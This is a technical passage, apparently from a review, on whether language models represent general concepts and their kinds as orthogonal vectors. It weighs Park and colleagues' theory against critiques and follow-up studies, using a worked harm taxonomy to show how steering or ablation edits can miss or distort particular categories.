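The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the unembedding vectors directly to activations from intermediate layers and measured how often the top-scoring token was the right answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in each of five models, this measure predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could recover the answers to five kinds of factual question with more than 70 percent accuracy, but the unembedding vectors recovered none, and steering near that depth did little or nothing. These tests used single-token answers. For refusal, which is a different kind of output, Billa found a usable direction in the middle layer of a small Llama model.

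### A child that barely contains the parent

The arithmetic so far relies on every child having the same amount of the parent. Suppose the vector for privacy violation is (0.5, 0, 0, 2) instead, while fraud and violence stay as they were. Its squared length is 4.25, and ablating the parent removes 0.25 of that, or about 6 percent. Its cosine with harm is 0.24, compared with 0.83 for the other children.

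Steering also no longer preserves the odds among the children. With the same starting probabilities as before, steering by −0.5 to suppress harm cuts fraud from 10 percent to 2.6 percent, but privacy violation only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. Steering by +0.5 lowers privacy violation to 4.2 percent, because it boosts the other two harms much more and the probabilities must sum to 100 percent.

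Park and colleagues' theory rules this case out because it gives every member of a category the same projection onto the parent. In their terms, privacy violation would not be a child of this harm vector. But a safety team can still list it under harm, regardless of the model's geometry. A developer can catch the problem before editing by measuring each listed child's projection onto the parent, but this check doesn't cover harms that nobody has listed.

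An edit to the parent can also miss a child that does contain it, if the editing tool represents the two badly. A developer can use a sparse autoencoder to edit a concept by turning the concept's learned feature, or latent, up or down. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data in which a child feature occurred only together with its parent. The parent latent learned to fire only when the child was absent, and the child latent absorbed the parent's direction. In the worked example, a text about fraud would activate a single latent along (3, 2, 0, 0), so switching off the harm latent would have no effect on that text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same fault in a standard sparse autoencoder and presents a variant whose parent latent stays active whichever child is present, at least on artificial data.

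### A tilted parent

An estimate of the parent can also include some of one child. If half the harmful texts in a sample are about violence and half are about harm in general, their average is (3, 0, 1, 0). The cosine between this estimate and the true parent is 0.95, so the estimate looks accurate.

To ablate the tilted vector from fraud, divide their dot product, 9, by the vector's squared length, 10, and subtract 0.9 times the vector:

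(3, 2, 0, 0) − 0.9 × (3, 0, 1, 0) = (0.3, 2, −0.9, 0).

The edit leaves fraud with a tenth of its parent component and changes its value on the violence-specific coordinate from 0 to −0.9. If later layers read that coordinate, they will treat a text about fraud as less violent than a neutral one. Privacy violation gets the same unintended change. Violence ends up at (−0.3, 0, 0.9, 0). Although the edit looks general, it affects violence more than fraud, removing 93 percent of violence's squared length and 62 percent of fraud's.

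Autoencoders can produce such a tilt even when the sample is balanced. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained an autoencoder with only one latent on data containing a parent feature and its child. The latent mixed the two, and its cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, compared with a third in the example above.

Balancing the sample only partly solves the problem. As the calculation with LEACE's condition showed, equal numbers of texts on the three children give (3, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔), which has a component along each of those children and none along any other. The difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker found worked better for steering, therefore also directly reflects which harms the developer happened to collect.

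### Editing the parent, each child or the whole subspace

Even an edit aimed at one child changes its siblings if it uses the child's whole vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls directions that are not orthogonal "entangled", because changing an activation along one also changes it along the other. It cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests. In the worked example, siblings are entangled through the parent. Ablating the fraud vector from violence leaves about (0.9, −1.4, 2, 0), which removes nearly half of violence's squared length.

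Ablating the children one after another is also a problem, because a later ablation can make the projection onto an earlier child nonzero again. For example, ablating the fraud vector from the harm vector (3, 0, 0, 0) reduces its projection onto fraud from 2.5 to 0, but then ablating the violence vector changes that projection to −0.5.

A cleaner edit to a child would remove only its specific part. Ablating (0, 1, 0, 0) turns fraud into (3, 0, 0, 0), the vector for harm in general, and leaves violence and privacy violation unchanged. But this requires a good estimate of the parent, because the specific part is what remains after subtracting the parent from the child.

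Blackmail is not on the list. If its vector is (3, 0, 0, 0, 2), with its specific part on a fifth coordinate, ablating the parent removes 69 percent of its squared length, the same share as for the other children. Removing only the specific parts of fraud, violence and privacy violation would leave blackmail unchanged.

The most thorough edit removes the parent and all the child-specific parts at once. In the original example, this moves every concept to the origin, so the averages are equal and no linear classifier can find any of the listed harms. It also removes whatever else those dimensions contain. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* estimates that information about parents and children in a single domain occupies roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. If harm needed as many, removing them from a model with 2,048 dimensions would take out 7 to 12 percent of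 the space. The model might also lose abilities that a developer wants to keep, such as warning a user that an email is a scam.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for removing a concept from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. After using each method to erase a parent concept such as "vehicle" or "food", they prompted the model for its children, such as a car or a large pizza. For 8 of the 11 parent concepts, the images still showed a member of the erased category roughly 80 to 97 percent of the time. Erasing specific versions of an object one after another, such as "red couch" and "large couch", suppressed the object more effectively than erasing them all at once.

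The erasures also damaged concepts the model was supposed to keep, especially those closest to the target. Accuracy on these fell from about 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent, depending on the method. For example, after the erasure of "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair. These methods change a model's weights instead of ablating a measured parent direction, so their failure is not evidence against the geometry. But it shows that an edit can stop a model from producing a general concept by name while leaving most kinds of that concept in place.

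*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) groups the concepts to erase by parent, for example several celebrities under "person", and trains one shared set of parameters to erase each group. The training still targets each named child, but each group needs only one edit. For a harm taxonomy, the equivalent would be one edit for all five of CatQA's kinds of fraud.

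## Tests on ordinary nouns, and whether the geometry is trivial

The direct evidence for this geometry comes from ordinary English words. In two open models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, Park and colleagues found that a parent's vector is nearly orthogonal to the child-specific part, as their theorem requires. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that lists of random words give the same result. Anyone who repeats the measurement on fraud and violence will probably find some right angles, but only those that could have come out differently would be evidence for the geometry.

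### The WordNet experiments

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and links each synset to more general ones. Park and colleagues treated each synset as a concept. Each concept's word list included the words of every synset below it, so "dog" was on the lists for both mammal and animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

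They first tested whether each concept has a vector. They fitted the vector to 70 percent of a concept's words and projected the other 30 percent onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and randomly chosen words close to 0. Then they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "invoice", and repeated the test. The held-out words now averaged close to 0. Since the held-out words were not used in the fit, the result with the real vectors is good evidence that the words of a concept share a direction.

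Shuffling also removed the similarity between siblings, which became nearly orthogonal. Parents and children stayed similar because their lists share words.

To test edits, Park and colleagues took the difference between two parents' vectors, scaled it to length one and added it to the last activation. The table shows the average and standard deviation, over all word pairs, of the resulting change in log-odds between the two words.

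| Direction added | Change in its own contrast | Contrast between two children | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, each direction strongly shifts its own contrast and hardly shifts the contrast between two children, as the theory predicts. But the test is weaker than it looks, because these changes in log-odds do not depend on the text. The table therefore describes the model's stored vectors and could be produced without running the model. Park and colleagues also fitted these directions to all the words on each list, including those in the table.

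Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random tokens along any direction of length one has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The standard deviations for the child pairs are similar, at 1.14 to 1.54. Adding the plant-to-animal direction therefore disturbs a typical mammal–reptile pair about as much as it would disturb two random tokens, but these disturbances average out, as the theory predicts.

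The central test was to measure the cosine between v(parent) and v(child) − v(parent) for every concept in the hierarchy. This cosine was close to 0, as part (a) of the theorem predicts. The cosine between successive steps down the hierarchy, the subject of part (d), was also close to 0. Results were much the same for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B.

### Random words and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code, with the same settings, on two collections of words that ChatGPT generated. One had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. The first category included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The other collection grouped emotion words into six categories, including joy, sadness and anger.

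The plots for the nonsense categories looked like those for animals. The words showed the same right angles, and the categories formed a simplex. Golechha and colleagues also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and still found right angles and polytopes for the animal lists. They concluded that researchers can't use the geometry to infer anything specific about what a model has learned.

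They give two reasons for this. Whitening spreads the vocabulary as evenly as possible over all directions, which tends to make word vectors more nearly orthogonal. And in 2,048 dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway, with cosines of about 0.02. The definition of a causal inner product does not rule this out, because it requires certain concepts to be orthogonal but none to be non-orthogonal.

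A handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a polytope with a corner at each vector. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which almost never happens in so many dimensions. Golechha and colleagues point out that even with more categories than dimensions, a random vector is unlikely to fall inside the polytope formed by the others unless the number of categories is astronomical. Finding that mammal, bird and fish form a triangle is therefore no evidence that the model treats them as a category.

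### The six-token example

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the point about right angles with an imaginary vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have six entries. Because there are as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all six vectors orthogonal and of length one (ignoring the centering). They then call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". These categories are made up and unrelated to how anyone uses the tokens.

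They write the blegg vector as a + b + c and the lant vector as a, and state that part (a) of the theorem holds. With those vectors it does not:

v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The mistake is in the length of the blegg vector. Under the theory, a concept's vector must have the same dot product with each of its members as with itself. The sum a + b + c has a dot product of 1 with each blegg and 3 with itself. The average, (a + b + c)/3, has a dot product of 1/3 with both. Using the average gives

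v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The blegg vector is also orthogonal to the contrast between lant and nant, since it has a dot product of 1/3 with each. With this correction, a meaningless hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly.

Park and colleagues accept the underlying point. In an appendix, they take a child list of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent list of the same words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the word vectors are random, the parent list's average is nearly orthogonal to the child-specific part, simply because the parent list contains the child list.

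The overlap between the lists is essential here, and high dimension alone would not be enough. Suppose the vectors for a parent w and a child z have length one and are unrelated, so that their dot product is about 0. Then

v(w) · (v(z) − v(w)) = 0 − 1 = −1,

and, because the difference has length √2, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The subtraction puts a negative copy of the parent into the difference. To get a right angle, the child's vector must contain exactly one copy of the parent's. Lant contains one copy of blegg because a is one of the tokens that define a blegg.

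The same calculation gives a different result for part (b), which says that a parent is orthogonal to the contrast between two of its children. If all three vectors are unrelated, the parent's dot product with each child is about 0, and so is the difference between those products. The objection from high dimension therefore succeeds completely here, since we would expect a right angle between "harm" and "fraud minus violence" even if the three concepts had nothing in common.

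### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues looked at where joy words such as "mirth" and "bliss" fall along the vector for sadness. They expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites, but the values clustered around zero, much as they would for unrelated words. An earlier, shorter version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, says that a transformation with this effect "makes steering both ways impossible".

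However, Park and colleagues' theory predicts a projection of zero for words like "bliss". Adding the sadness vector is supposed to make sadness words more likely without changing the relative odds of other words. If "bliss" had a negative projection onto this vector, adding the vector would make "bliss" less likely relative to "oak". The vector distinguishes sadness words from all other words, including words for joy and furniture.

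Two opposites can therefore be orthogonal, like mammal and bird in the earlier toy case. Joy and sadness would share the vector for emotion, and only their child-specific parts would point in opposite directions. Steering both ways is still possible, because adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector makes joy words more likely and sadness words less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse.

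A better test would subtract the vector for emotion from the vectors for joy and sadness, then compare the results. If six emotions sit at the corners of a regular simplex with the parent at its center, any two have a cosine of −0.2 after this subtraction. Joy and sadness would therefore need a cosine well below −0.2 to count as opposites rather than just two of six kinds of emotion. The plots in the critique do not show this comparison.

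The same problem arises for virtue and vice. A model could treat loyalty and betrayal as related even if their vectors were at a right angle. According to the theory, subtracting the betrayal vector would make betrayal words less likely but would not promote loyalty, because "loyal" would remain exactly as likely relative to "oak" as before.

The parent of loyalty and betrayal would also be something like moral relevance rather than goodness. Adding the parent's vector would make words for both more likely, in equal proportion. A developer who wanted a model to favor loyalty would need the contrast, loyalty minus betrayal. The parent–child theorem does not determine whether that contrast resembles the one between honesty and deceit, so that a single good-versus-bad direction serves both. That has to be tested empirically.

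### The controls in the 2025 version

Park and colleagues first released their paper in June 2024, and it won first prize at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML that year. Golechha and colleagues objected that the results in that early version were trivial. The version of February 18, 2025, which appeared at the conference ICLR, contains three controls that bear directly on this objection. It does not cite the critique, so the controls may not have been a response to it. Golechha and colleagues also presented their critique at ICLR, still describing the results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

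In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine was far from 0. This rules out the possibility that any two concepts in a high-dimensional space would pass the test. But the control is fairly weak, because unrelated vectors already give a cosine of about −0.71, and it doesn't account for overlapping word lists.

In another test, they shuffled the unembedding vectors but kept the word lists the same. The cosine stayed close to 0, as expected from the six-token example. So the right angles they found with complete word lists are not, on their own, evidence about the model.

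In the third and most important control, they drew a separate random sample of 70 percent of each concept's words and fitted the concept's vector to that sample. A word could now be in the sample for mammal but not in the sample for animal, so the parent's list no longer contained the child's. The cosine then moved from 0 to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors, but stayed close to 0 with the real ones.

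A short calculation shows where a figure like −0.2 comes from. Take a parent with 100 words, 50 of which also belong to the child, and give every word a random vector of length one, orthogonal to the others. Sampling leaves 70 words for the parent and 35 for the child, with about 24.5 in common. If each concept's vector is the average of its sample, then

v(child) · v(parent) = 24.5 / (35 × 70) = 0.010,

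while the parent's squared length is 1/70, or about 0.014. The child now contains only 70 percent of a copy of the parent, and the cosine works out at −0.24. That is more than ten times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma-2B.

Real words escape this effect because they resemble one another, so it hardly matters which of them end up in the sample. Suppose the average dot product is 0.3 between two different bird words, 0.3 between two fish words, and 0.1 between a bird word and a fish word. If each list is long and animal consists of equal numbers of both, then

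v(animal) · v(bird) = (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2,

|v(animal)|² = (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.2.

The two are equal, so the parent is orthogonal to the child-specific part, even if no word appears in both samples.

This answers the objection about nonsense categories, at least for part (a). Shuffling the vectors is the same as filling each category with random words. Once the word lists no longer contain one another, only the real categories pass the test. Untrained vectors should fail too, because they are just as unrelated to meaning as shuffled ones.

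But the calculation also shows that, to pass the test, the children only have to be coherent groups, and about equally coherent. If fish words had an average dot product of 0.5 with one another instead of 0.3, the parent would have a cosine of −0.26 with the bird-specific part and +0.26 with the fish-specific part. Similarly, a harm category with a narrow vocabulary, such as phishing, might make up more than its share of the parent, while a diffuse one, such as misinformation, might make up less.

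### Objections that remain

The controls do not cover the polytopes, because Park and colleagues' plots of mammals, birds and fish have no shuffled version. The finding that random lists also form simplices therefore still holds, and we would learn almost nothing about how a model represents harm from finding that 14 categories of harm form a simplex.

The plots of the animal hierarchy are also weak evidence for either side. A reader commenting on the critique points out that the plotted words are the same ones that define the axes. Mammal words score high on both the animal and mammal axes because they helped to fit both vectors. The nonsense words also helped to fit the vectors for their own categories, so they had to end up in the corresponding place. The plots therefore could not have shown a difference between real and random categories.

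The role of whitening is harder to settle. Park and colleagues report that the right angles disappear without it, which they regard as support for the causal inner product. Golechha and colleagues regard whitening as the source of the effect. The shuffled vectors were also whitened but failed the third control, which counts against that explanation. Even so, the choice of whitening has no independent justification.

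Finally, Golechha and colleagues question whether words can define a concept. Going from "king" to "queen" changes the gender, but it also changes a word starting with k to one starting with q, and a playing card to the one ranked below it. Long lists of words reduce this ambiguity, but they help little with concepts such as sycophancy and truthfulness, which Golechha and colleagues give as examples of important concepts that can't be reduced to a choice between single tokens.

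### Geometry from word co-occurrence

If the right angles are real, they need an explanation. Park and colleagues derive them from a requirement on edits. In May 2026, Nava and Wyart offered a simpler explanation, that the tendency of related words to appear near each other in text is enough to produce the right angles.

Their starting point is word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word a vector based on the words around it. They measure how strongly two words i and j are associated by

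M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

where P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words within a short stretch of text. If the words meet only as often as chance predicts, M is 0. If they meet three times as often, M is 1. Word2vec in effect chooses vectors whose dot products approximate these values.

Nava and Wyart then measured how M depends on the number of steps between two words in WordNet. On average it falls off roughly exponentially, and the curve they fitted is

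M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps).

On this curve, a word and its parent appear together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and two siblings about 1.18 times as often. For words four steps apart, such as "bird" and "flower", the ratio is only 1.01.

They proved what kind of geometry follows if M depends only on the number of steps. In a small example hierarchy, organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The principal components of the seven word vectors are the directions along which the vectors vary most, measured here from the origin. All seven words have the same sign along the first component. The second separates the plant side from the animal side, and the next two separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The eigenvalues measure how much the words vary along each component. Calculated from the fitted curve, they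 are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 and 1.80.

The proof uses the symmetry between bird and fish, which are equally distant from every other word. A pattern that assigns +1 to bird and −1 to fish therefore cancels out for each of those words, which keeps it separate from the patterns that distinguish larger branches. The larger branches come first because more words contribute to them.

To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted components with those of actual vectors. Both word2vec and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction substantially better than they did after the words were randomly reassigned. Gemma-2B's vectors matched both with and without whitening, so whitening is not responsible for this coarse-to-fine pattern, even though Park and colleagues needed it to get their right angles.

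Nava and Wyart also constructed artificial vectors from the fitted curve and applied Park and colleagues' test to them, including the independent 70 percent samples. The cosines between parents and child-specific parts clustered near 0, as they did for Gemma-2B, while random parents gave values well away from 0. The artificial vectors encode only distances in WordNet, so it is not very surprising that they reproduce its hierarchy. This explanation of the geometry is persuasive because Nava and Wyart found the same dependence on distance in real text.

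The mechanism is the same as in the calculation with birds and fish. Bird words appear with each other more often than with fish words, and bird and fish words appear together more often than either does with plant words. Averaging over such groups makes the parent nearly orthogonal to what distinguishes each child. The right angles are only approximate, even in the artificial vectors with no noise, whereas Park and colleagues' theorem makes them exact.

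A table of word counts also produces right angles between a parent and its child-specific parts, so these angles are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for general concepts and their kinds. Nava and Wyart conclude that function does not drive this organization, though function may benefit from it. Their results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce these angles, but leave open whether anything else contributes when a transformer learns to predict text. They describe extending their work to transformer training as an open challenge.

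This explanation doesn't change the consequences for editing at the last layer, which depend on where the vectors lie, not how they got there. But it does suggest that a harm hierarchy would require words for fraud and words for violence to appear together more often than either appears with unrelated words. That is plausible in news reports about crime, but less so in general, because people often discuss fraud alongside banks, invoices and insurance. The vector for fraud might therefore be more similar to the vector for finance than to the one for assault. Loyalty and betrayal probably occur in many of the same stories, which would make their vectors similar despite their opposite moral value. Researchers could check such predictions before examining a model by counting how often these words appear together in a large body of text.

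However, word counts have a limit that matters especially for moral language. Nava and Wyart excluded candidate words with more than one sense, and they note that their analysis does not cover how a model uses context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "abuse".

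## From word vectors to activations inside the network

Park and colleagues' theory covers single words at the last layer. But a story can describe a betrayal without naming it. If a model represents that betrayal, it does so in the activations it computes from the whole passage, and developers usually edit those activations in the middle layers. The geometry therefore matters for moral concepts only if something like it exists in the middle layers. Two 2026 studies looked for it there, but neither used moral concepts.

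### What changes before the last layer

At the last layer, adding a vector shifts the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount in every text. An edit in a middle layer has to pass through the remaining layers first. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes the effect using the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. For a small α, adding αv changes the log-odds between tokens y₁ and y₀ by approximately

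α [(Jv)(y₁) − (Jv)(y₀)].

At the last layer, J consists of the unembedding vectors and is the same for every text. In earlier layers it depends on the text, so the same refusal vector might strongly promote "cannot" after one request and hardly at all after another.

The angle between two directions also becomes a poorer guide to how edits along them affect the output. Suppose the directions for fraud and violence are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and the later layers depend only on the second coordinate. The cosine between the directions is 0.92, but steering along them changes the output in opposite ways. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that nearly parallel vectors can have opposite effects on the output.

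Whitening is also a complication, because Park and colleagues whitened with the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which the model does not apply to its middle layers. Researchers who study those layers can use raw activations or whiten them with the activations' own covariance. Neither choice is guaranteed to give the angles of the original theory, and the two can give very different angles. For example, two harms may have a high raw cosine because of one dominant coordinate that has little to do with harm, in which case whitening would lower the cosine. But whitening can also mislead, because it gives a coordinate containing only noise as much weight as any other.

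### Linear maps from children to parents

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied hierarchies of locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. Many of the names take several tokens. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model chose the right parent in a multiple-choice question, so that a failure would not simply reflect missing knowledge.

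For "Osaka" and its parent "Japan", they took the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in layer 21. They then approximated the computation between these layers by a linear map:

parent ≈ W · child + b.

They estimated W by averaging the Jacobian over only eight examples, with a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running a map backwards turns the activation for "Japan" into a vector for "part of Japan" in the children's layer. They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

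The accuracy score is the proportion of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. For the causal score, the researchers subtracted the correct parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and added another parent's. The edit succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. After the edit, the model classified the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but it still classified LeBron James as a basketball player. The table lists accuracy, then the causal score, for cases that all four models had answered correctly.

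| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

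Parent concepts are fairly easy to read from the middle layers but harder to change. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified an organism's parent 80 percent of the time, while edits succeeded 12 percent of the time. The causal scores also depend on the prompt. For locations in Llama 3.2 3B, success rose from 0.62 to 0.83 when a plain unfinished sentence such as "Osaka is part of" replaced the multiple-choice question.

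Edits along simpler directions succeeded less often. For persons in Llama 3.1 8B, edits based on the average activations of each parent's children, effectively a difference in means, succeeded 10 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for edits from a linear classifier and 65 percent for edits from the maps. A failed edit along a difference in means or a probe direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable parent direction.

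The method handles each level separately, so its answers can be inconsistent. For example, it correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. Similarly, one map might correctly place phishing under fraud while another fails to place fraud under harm.

The success of these linear maps shows only that a parent's vector can be computed from a child's. Because a linear map can rotate and stretch a vector, the results do not show that the child's vector contains the parent's, and they do not establish the right angles that Park and colleagues' theory predicts. The estimate of 150 to 250 dimensions per domain is the number of directions at which the maps worked best. All parents at one level of a domain share those directions, and each parent still has a single vector.

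### What separate domains would mean for an ethics parent

Sakata and colleagues also trained maps on one domain and tested them on another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the causal scores fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The subspaces the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them.

The parent vectors were arranged similarly across domains. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of these sets of vectors by tracking how clusters and loops form as the points are joined at growing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from sources such as film reviews. Some of this gap may come from processing, since the vectors for the hierarchical domains had passed through the learned maps and the nouns' activations had not.

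If harm is a single domain, these results offer some support for a parent-level edit, because maps fitted on some branches of a domain worked on others. An edit developed on fraud and violence might work on blackmail. But a model might instead group fraud with finance, assault with bodies and medicine, and privacy violation with data and computers. An ethics direction estimated from violent texts could then detect fraud quite accurately and still fail to change how the model handles fraud. Each domain might have its own harm direction, in a similar arrangement, and a developer would have to edit each one.

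The evidence does not show which of these possibilities is correct. Locations and persons have no common parent more specific than "thing", and Sakata and colleagues did not test a concept whose children come from several domains. A researcher could find out by fitting a harm direction on financial crimes alone and then using it to steer the model on texts about assault.

### Angles between parents and children at every layer

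In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles themselves in 25 image models and 19 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. Their concepts were classes from the image collection ImageNet, with parents taken from WordNet, and each concept's vector was the average over its members. They reduced the activations to at most 500 dimensions and whitened them with the activations' own covariance. They cite a 2023 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch for the whitening, but that paper did not use the covariance of the activations.

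The first row of the table gives cosines averaged over layers and WordNet pairs. In the second row, a random unrelated concept replaces the parent.

| Reference concept | Child and reference | Child minus reference, and reference | Two siblings, each minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random concept | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

Child concepts resemble their parents, the child-specific part is on average orthogonal to the parent, and the specific parts of siblings point partly away from each other. This pattern held at every layer. For random concepts, the cosine between the parent and the child-specific part was −0.71, as expected for unrelated vectors of equal length. The differences between concepts also matched well across language models after a rotation, with an average cosine of 0.91. Findings about kinds of animals in one language model are therefore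 likely to hold in another.

But two of the three parent results could follow from arithmetic. Suppose a parent has k equally large children and its vector p is the average of theirs. The child-specific parts then add up to zero, so their average dot product with p is exactly 0. If they also have equal lengths and equal angles between them, the cosine between any two is

−1 / (k − 1).

This is −0.50 for three children, −0.33 for four and −0.25 for five. A value of −0.30 is about what four or five children would give even if they had nothing in common.

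This depends on how the parents' averages were formed, and Shang and colleagues do not say whether the members of "mammal" include those of "dog". If they do, only the 0.72 is informative. Four unrelated child vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with their average. To reach 0.72, the siblings would need a cosine of about 0.36 with one another, so they probably share a component. The random-concept control cannot settle this, because a random concept is not the average of the children. A better control would average groups of unrelated concepts and treat each average as a parent.

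The average cosine can also be 0 when individual children have different cosines. In the four models for which Shang and colleagues plot individual pairs, the cosines are spread symmetrically around 0. A negative cosine means the child contains less than a full copy of the parent, as privacy violation does in the earlier example.

### Sparse autoencoders with parents and children built in

These studies relied on hierarchies that people had drawn up. Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for parents and children without one. For each activation, an encoder gives every latent in a large dictionary a strength, keeps perhaps the 32 strongest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then adds up the vectors of the remaining latents, weighted by strength, and training makes the sum as close as possible to the original activation.

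The limit on active latents encourages absorption, because leaving the parent's latent off lets another latent be active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories, in which a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to include a latent for that name.

The Matryoshka design counters this by training nested dictionaries. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest had 2,048 latents and the largest 65,536, and each had to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. This pushes the first latents to be general. In a test using latents for a word's first letter, the rate of absorption was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design, while the variance explained fell only from 72 to 70 percent. However, that test is about spelling, and the design might not preserve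 a general latent for harm as well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, including Park and Veitch, built the parent–child structure into the autoencoder. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and runs only when that latent is active. The small autoencoder selects one sublatent, so the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard sparse autoencoder and had less absorption.

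One top-level latent, for marriage, had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another, for the San Francisco Bay Area, had one for Stanford. These are closer to topics and subtopics than to the theory's parents and children, since divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. Betrayal might appear under loyalty in the same way. Because the design forces every sublatent to have a parent, such pairs are not evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The design does not force a sublatent's vector to be orthogonal to its parent's, so measuring the angle between them would still be informative.

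The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) picks one vector at a time, subtracts its contribution and continues with the remainder. The remainder is always orthogonal to the vector just picked, which encourages right angles between levels whether or not the model has them. On artificial hierarchies, this encoder recovered structure that standard and Matryoshka designs missed. It did less well on a real language model, GPT-2 small, where *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that it reconstructed the activations best but showed more absorption than a standard design.

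Cao and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of identifying parent-child pairs, which counts one latent as another's parent if it is active nearly every time the other is. By this rule, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat". Another latent, which had no clear meaning and fired on 20 percent of all tokens, counted as the parent of many others. A latent for questions would be active on all 550 of CatQA's prompts, so the rule could count it as the parent of every harm category.

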